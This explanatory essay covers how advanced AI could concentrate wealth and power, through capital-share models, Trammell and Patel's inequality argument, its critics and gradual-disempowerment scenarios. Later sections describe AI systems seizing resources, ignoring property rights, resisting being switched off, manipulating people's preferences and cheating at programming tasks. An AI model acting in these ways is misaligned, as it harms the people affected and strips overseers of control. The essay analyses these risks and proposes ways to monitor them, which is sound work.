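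The case for bargaining together begins with the price of information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero even if it was expensive to produce. Copyright and secrecy have kept the price up, but AI makes it easier to extract the useful part of a text without copying the protected part. Vincent and colleagues fear that only very large companies will then be able to profit from new information, and that everyone else will stop producing it. They call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which a few owners, or even one, end up with nearly all capital and information.

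Suppose 100 newspapers have archives that would add 200 to the value of a model if a company had them all. The archives overlap, so each adds only 1 if the company already has the other 99. A newspaper that negotiates alone, after the other 99 have agreed to sell, can expect half of that 1. If the company treats every newspaper as the last, they get 50 in total. If they negotiate together, they can withhold the full 200 and get 100. This assumes that the company can't take the archives without permission, which is doubtful because AI companies have already trained on material scraped from the web, some of it pirated.

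The newspapers might also be breaking the law, because competition rules often forbid rivals to agree on prices. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to issue "safe harbor" rules that define when joint bargaining is legal. They also want producers to license their work in ways that prevent AI companies from obtaining it indirectly, and researchers to develop better methods for measuring how much a piece of data improves a model, because otherwise neither side knows what the data is worth.

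They prefer bargaining to relying on regulation alone, because AI companies have political influence and rules are slow to change and hard to coordinate between countries. They also think freely available models wouldn't solve the problem if the best models remained private or if only people with capital could profit from the open ones. But bargaining could also cause some concentration, because a coalition that charged every AI company the same large fee might put a company with twelve employees out of business while only inconveniencing Google.

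The proposal is most promising for information that doesn't exist yet. Newspapers can't easily take their old articles out of a model that has already learned from them, but they can refuse to supply next week's news. Scientists can withhold new measurements, and hospitals new patient records. That leverage would fade if AI systems could run their own experiments and do their own reporting, although a source who trusts a particular journalist may still refuse to talk to a machine.

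## How concentrated power could become

Shares in AI companies, licences for news archives and off switches for machines help their holders only if the rules behind them still apply once machines do most of the work. Forecasts of how concentrated power could become differ widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether today's property rights will hold. If those rights hold, most power goes to the people who own the most when automation arrives. If they fail, it is hard to predict from today's ownership who will be in charge. People could also keep everything they own and find that it no longer gives them much influence.

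### Talent for sale

Talent is hard to buy with money. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he started the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000. Elon Musk's SpaceX began two years later and had less funding for most of its history, yet it came to dominate the rocket business. A rich person who wants a brilliant engineer has to recognise one, outbid everyone else, and win over someone who may care more about rockets than pay.

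One influential argument holds that AI will remove most of these difficulties, so money will buy results more reliably than ever. Once an AI engineer has proved brilliant, anyone who can pay for the chips could run a thousand copies, and none would turn down the work for a more inspiring employer. People who start without money would lose the usual ways of getting it, because an investment fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without any human founders. Politics might stay open to them for longer, since voters will probably want humans in office.

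This view is nearly the opposite of Musk's forecast that money will stop being relevant. It assumes that many separate owners will still trade and therefore need prices. If it is right, today's ranking of fortunes could stay fixed, and people could be important in 2100 because a grandparent worked at a successful AI laboratory.

Scott Alexander's blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives eight reasons why this might not happen. The most convincing is that governments would step in. Voters who tolerate great fortunes while capitalism drives growth may be less tolerant when the rich are immortal and don't work. Alexander also suggests that the largest wealth gap could be between generations. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, and people born afterwards would start far behind.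 Thousandfold growth is an extreme guess, but early savers would have the same kind of advantage at much lower rates.

### Hammers and hands

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns, unless governments redistribute heavily or there is a shock such as a war. Trammell and Patel think this doesn't describe the past correctly but will probably hold in the future.

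In the past, capital and labour were complements, meaning that each was of limited use without the other. A carpenter gets little from a third hammer. When owners all accumulate hammers, the rent on each one falls and carpenters' wages rise, so the owners can end up with less total income. This has helped limit inequality.

A standard production function shows when the brake works. If technology stays the same, then

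capital income / wages = b × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

K/L is capital per worker, b is a constant, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise. Accumulating capital increases capital's share of income if σ is above 1 and reduces it if σ is below 1, which makes the exponent negative. The table starts from a capital share of 40%.

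| Capital per worker | Capital share if σ = 0.5 | Capital share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **As now** | 40% | 40% |
| **4 times as much** | 14% | 57% |
| **100 times as much** | 0.7% | 87% |

The capital share in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. It didn't collapse, as it does in the middle column, because new inventions kept letting each worker use more equipment. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital doesn't easily replace labour.

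AI could let capital replace workers, because a robot can use tools without a person. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls this "artificial labour". It does a worker's job, but its owner can buy, copy and accumulate it like any other machine. Adding more capital would then no longer make labour scarce, so that scarcity would stop limiting concentration.

### Inequality without wages

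The next step in the argument is that capital is much more unequally owned than the ability to work. Trammell and Patel give these figures on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1:

| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| **US income before redistribution** | 0.42 |
| **US wealth** | 0.75 |
| **US holdings of public company shares** | Above 0.9 |
| **Highest income figure on record for any country (South Africa, 2014)** | 0.63 |
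| **Income after full automation (illustration)** | 0.95 |

The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, matching the one for wealth. But poorer people hold much of their wealth in houses, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation, so the distribution of shares may be a better guide to future income inequality.

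A Gini of 0.95 is what a country would have if 5% of its people split all the income equally and everyone else got nothing. Trammell and Patel use the number to illustrate an extreme, not as an estimate. They also assume that everyone saves at the same rate, earns the same return, pays the same tax rate and avoids sudden losses. If rich people save at a higher rate or earn higher returns, the gap keeps growing. Suppose one family is a hundred times as rich as another, and its wealth grows by 20% a year while the other's grows by 18%. The first family would be about 230 times as rich as the second after fifty years, and about 540 times as rich after a century.

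Such a difference in returns is plausible. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small savers can't easily invest in these firms. New founders currently get some of the growth that would otherwise go to old fortunes, but that would stop if AI systems started the new companies and existing investors owned those systems.

Taking more risk wouldn't reliably help someone catch up. Suppose an investment is equally likely to multiply money by 2.2 or by 0.4 each year. Its average gain is 30%, but one good year and one bad year leave 2.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 of the original stake. An investor who starts each year with half their money in cash would instead have 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 times the original stake. Keeping half in cash is close to the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Over very long periods, people who roughly follow this rule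 would come to own nearly everything. Trammell and Patel expect the eventual owners to be people who start rich, save patiently, invest in this way and restrict what their heirs can do with the money. The restrictions matter because an heir who spent the fortune couldn't rebuild it from wages.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years because they have had many workers who could become much more productive with imported equipment. If machines could run without those workers, a country's relative income would depend mostly on how much capital it started with.

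### A capital share below 100%

The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that a rising capital share needn't reach 100%. Wages become negligible only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital grows without limit and wages don't keep up.

Capital keeps growing only while savers earn enough from it. Albrecht supposes that savers want a return of 3% a year and that AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware comes out. New hardware then has to earn 33% a year to be worth buying, no matter how much already exists. If returns ever fall below that, capital stops growing, perhaps when its share of income is 70% or 80%.

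The argument from obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because the progress that makes old chips worth less also lets the next saver buy more computing for the same money. Even if capital's share of income stopped at 80%, income would be extremely concentrated. If everyone earned the same wage and capital income were distributed like American wealth today, with a Gini of 0.75, the income Gini would be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, close to South Africa's, the highest on record.

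Albrecht's warning about taxing capital matters more while people still have jobs. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the government takes half, firms have to pay 10% before tax. Firms then use less capital, so workers produce less and earn less.

Power also depends on which kind of capital people own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI can do all the thinking and physical equipment becomes the bottleneck. Income from AI software may rise sharply at first, but its share of total income then falls towards zero, while the share going to chips, robots and other equipment approaches 100%. Owners of AI models could therefore end up with less power than owners of the machines that run them.

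### Who would own a galaxy

When Trammell and Patel published their essay in December 2025, Patel predicted that the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors would probably end up "controlling all the galaxies". This is more plausible than it sounds, because machines that build more machines would eventually run out of room on Earth, and if property law still applied, someone would own whatever they built in space.

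Critics reply that a share gives its owner power only because a state will defend it. An AI system stronger than any state would have no more need to respect shareholders' claims than Spanish soldiers had to respect the Aztecs' claim to their own gold. A chief executive whose AI obeyed nobody else could ignore a board that cited the company's rules to demand a resignation. Several powerful AI systems might agree to respect each other's property to avoid fighting, but they could leave people out of the agreement. Even an AI that cared about everyone might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge.

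In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, who compares relying on property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several that they left unstated:

- People survive, and the world still supports them.
- People, and not AI systems, own most of the capital.
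- People can still make sensible investment decisions when AI systems are far more capable than they are.
- Property rights hold indefinitely and on any scale, including galaxies.
- A government exists that can actually collect the taxes Trammell and Patel recommend.

The second premise may be the most fragile. If AI systems can't own anything, they will find it hard to trade and sign contracts. If they can own things, the best investors will be AI systems investing for themselves, and these systems could legally end up with nearly everything.

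Trammell and Patel wrote that they only wanted to explore what would follow if Piketty's model of inequality applied to an automated economy. That is a reasonable question, but Patel's remark about galaxies reads more like a forecast.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a broader criticism in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. Kulveit expects AI systems to own the capital because they will know more than human investors about which new kinds of capital will be valuable. Kulveit also thinks economists are wrong to treat people's preferences as fixed. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants, often just by explaining things, and AI systems far more capable than adults might change what adults want in the same way. Voters and shareholders could then keep all their legal rights but use them for somebody else's purposes.

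Economists' models also usually count only people as consumers, so they leave out AI systems that spend resources on their own aims. If a forecast depends on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true would be about 0.6% if they were independent. The actual chance is higher because the assumptions are related. If AI systems obey the law, for example, people are more likely to keep their property and governments are more likely to keep collecting taxes. But a detailed model can still be misleading if its result depends on something it leaves out.

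### How ownership could carry through

Ownership might survive if companies keep training AI systems roughly as they do now. Developers write rules for how a model should behave, such as serving its users well and not breaking the law, and then train it to follow them. A chief executive who wanted the model to make them a dictator would have to add that to a public document, or get the people who train and test the model to keep it secret. Shareholders, officials and many employees would object.

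Most of these people also owe their money or position to the present order and would want to preserve that order. Replacing it would be hard even without AI, and a fast transition would leave little time to design something else. Money and shares could therefore carry over largely by default. Alexander argues in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that if several companies held each other in check, or the government had strong AI systems of its own, overthrowing the state might be no easier than it is now.

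Opponents answer that models already break their rules, for instance by cheating at programming tasks, and that rules written for a chatbot may not restrain a system that can outwit its makers. An executive could also fill important posts with loyalists one at a time, as Stalin did. A company might not need a secret plot to favour itself over everyone else.

The argument that existing arrangements will continue is fairly strong if the threat is a lone executive, who would need many accomplices. It is much weaker if the threat is an AI system with aims its makers never intended, because such a system may not need accomplices. Keeping one's property might also preserve less power than it seems. In one scenario, people stay in charge and billionaires become trillionaires, but the trillionaires still rank below the few people who control the AI.

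### Rich people with little influence

Owners could lose their influence without anyone taking their property. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and workers receive about 60% of output. As in the intelligence curse, the pressure to serve people weakens once AI takes over their roles, even if every AI system does what its owner asked.

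Suppose a family owns a tenth of a shipping company. An AI system first chooses the company's routes, then its suppliers, and then its investments. Each time the directors overrule the system, the company loses money to a competitor whose directors don't overrule theirs. After some years the directors approve whatever it recommends, and the family votes at the annual meeting on proposals that only another AI system can explain. The family still gets its dividends, perhaps larger than ever, but it no longer decides anything important about the company.

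In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get even necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Government help might only shift power to the state. If citizens live on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes, they become more dependent on it and have less influence over it.

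Trammell and Patel are more hopeful that citizens could keep some power over the state. They suggest that people might have "real power" because they can destroy things, even if nobody needs them to produce anything. In the same comment on their essay, Kulveit replied that weapons such as biological ones threaten people much more than they threaten a government that runs on machines, and that a state facing such threats would have good reason to control its population more tightly. Kulveit seems right about the most destructive weapons. A limited power to interrupt production, such as the off switches that Trammell and Ho discuss, is a better candidate for keeping some power over the state, but only if the machines' operators can't disable it.

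*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. That is a fair objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, since a long pause would give people time to rebuild their influence. But the paper doesn't explain how the shipping company's directors would regain influence once they had come to rely on the AI system.

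### An economy shared with machines

Growiec and colleagues describe a later stage they call a dual economy. AI systems keep the income they earn and buy equipment with it, while respecting people's existing property. Managers might give them this authority to stay competitive, the law might recognise them as persons, or the systems might act through human front men. People and AI systems both accumulate capital, but the AI systems' capital grows much faster.

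Suppose people's economy starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while the machines' economy starts at 1 and grows by 30%.

| | People's economy | Machines' economy | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| **After 20 years** | 181 | 190 | 49% |
| **After 40 years** | 326 | 36,119 | 0.9% |

After forty years, people would be more than three times as rich, and nobody would have stolen anything from them. But their share of the economy would have fallen from almost all of it to less than a hundredth. For most of the first decade, the machines' economy would look like a promising niche.

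Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among people might eventually fall in this case, because people would no longer own the most productive capital. The Gini coefficient could therefore fall even as people lose an enormous amount of power. They also note that inequality within a country is the same whether the gains go to foreigners or to AI systems. People in a country that uses AI but owns none of it could therefore experience something like the dual economy much earlier, while people abroad still own all the machines.

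The arrangement might not last if both economies needed the same land, energy and minerals. AI systems with enough power might then stop respecting people's property and decide how much income people got, possibly none.

### Telling the cases apart

| | Who ends up powerful | What people would notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Owners keep their property and control** | People who started with the most capital and kept saving | Boards can still dismiss executives, and courts can still make AI companies pay |
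| **Owners keep their property but lose influence** | AI systems, and the organisations they run | People are well off, but AI systems make more of the decisions and spend more without approval |
| **A few people override the owners** | Whoever controls the training and instructions of the best AI systems | Leaders ignore boards and courts, or secretly change whom the systems obey |
| **AI systems disregard property** | AI systems | Systems take resources without permission or resist being switched off, or there is no warning at all |

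Many of the most obvious changes, such as soaring share prices, fewer jobs and a rising capital share, could come before any of these outcomes. It would be more informative to watch what happens when the people who own an AI system, or have legal authority over it, want something different from the people who operate it. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models when the US government ordered it to, and challenged a separate government decision in court. Both responses suggest that the law still governed the company, although the first also showed how quickly the state could override a company's control of its own products.

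Separating the first row from the second requires statistics that governments don't normally collect. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Unsupervised spending is probably easier to measure than decisions, because payment records exist and an auditor can check whether a person approved each purchase. Decisions are harder to count because the paperwork looks much the same whether a director thinks about each recommendation or just signs it.

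Another sign could be how much AI systems depend on people for repairs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that need continual restoration, which they can get by being useful to people, who then look after them, or by investing in restoring themselves. Serving people is the better strategy until investment in self-repair yields enough, and that point comes later if people are good at rewarding helpful systems. One way to watch for it would be to estimate how long data centres, chip factories and power plants would keep running if every human technician stopped work.
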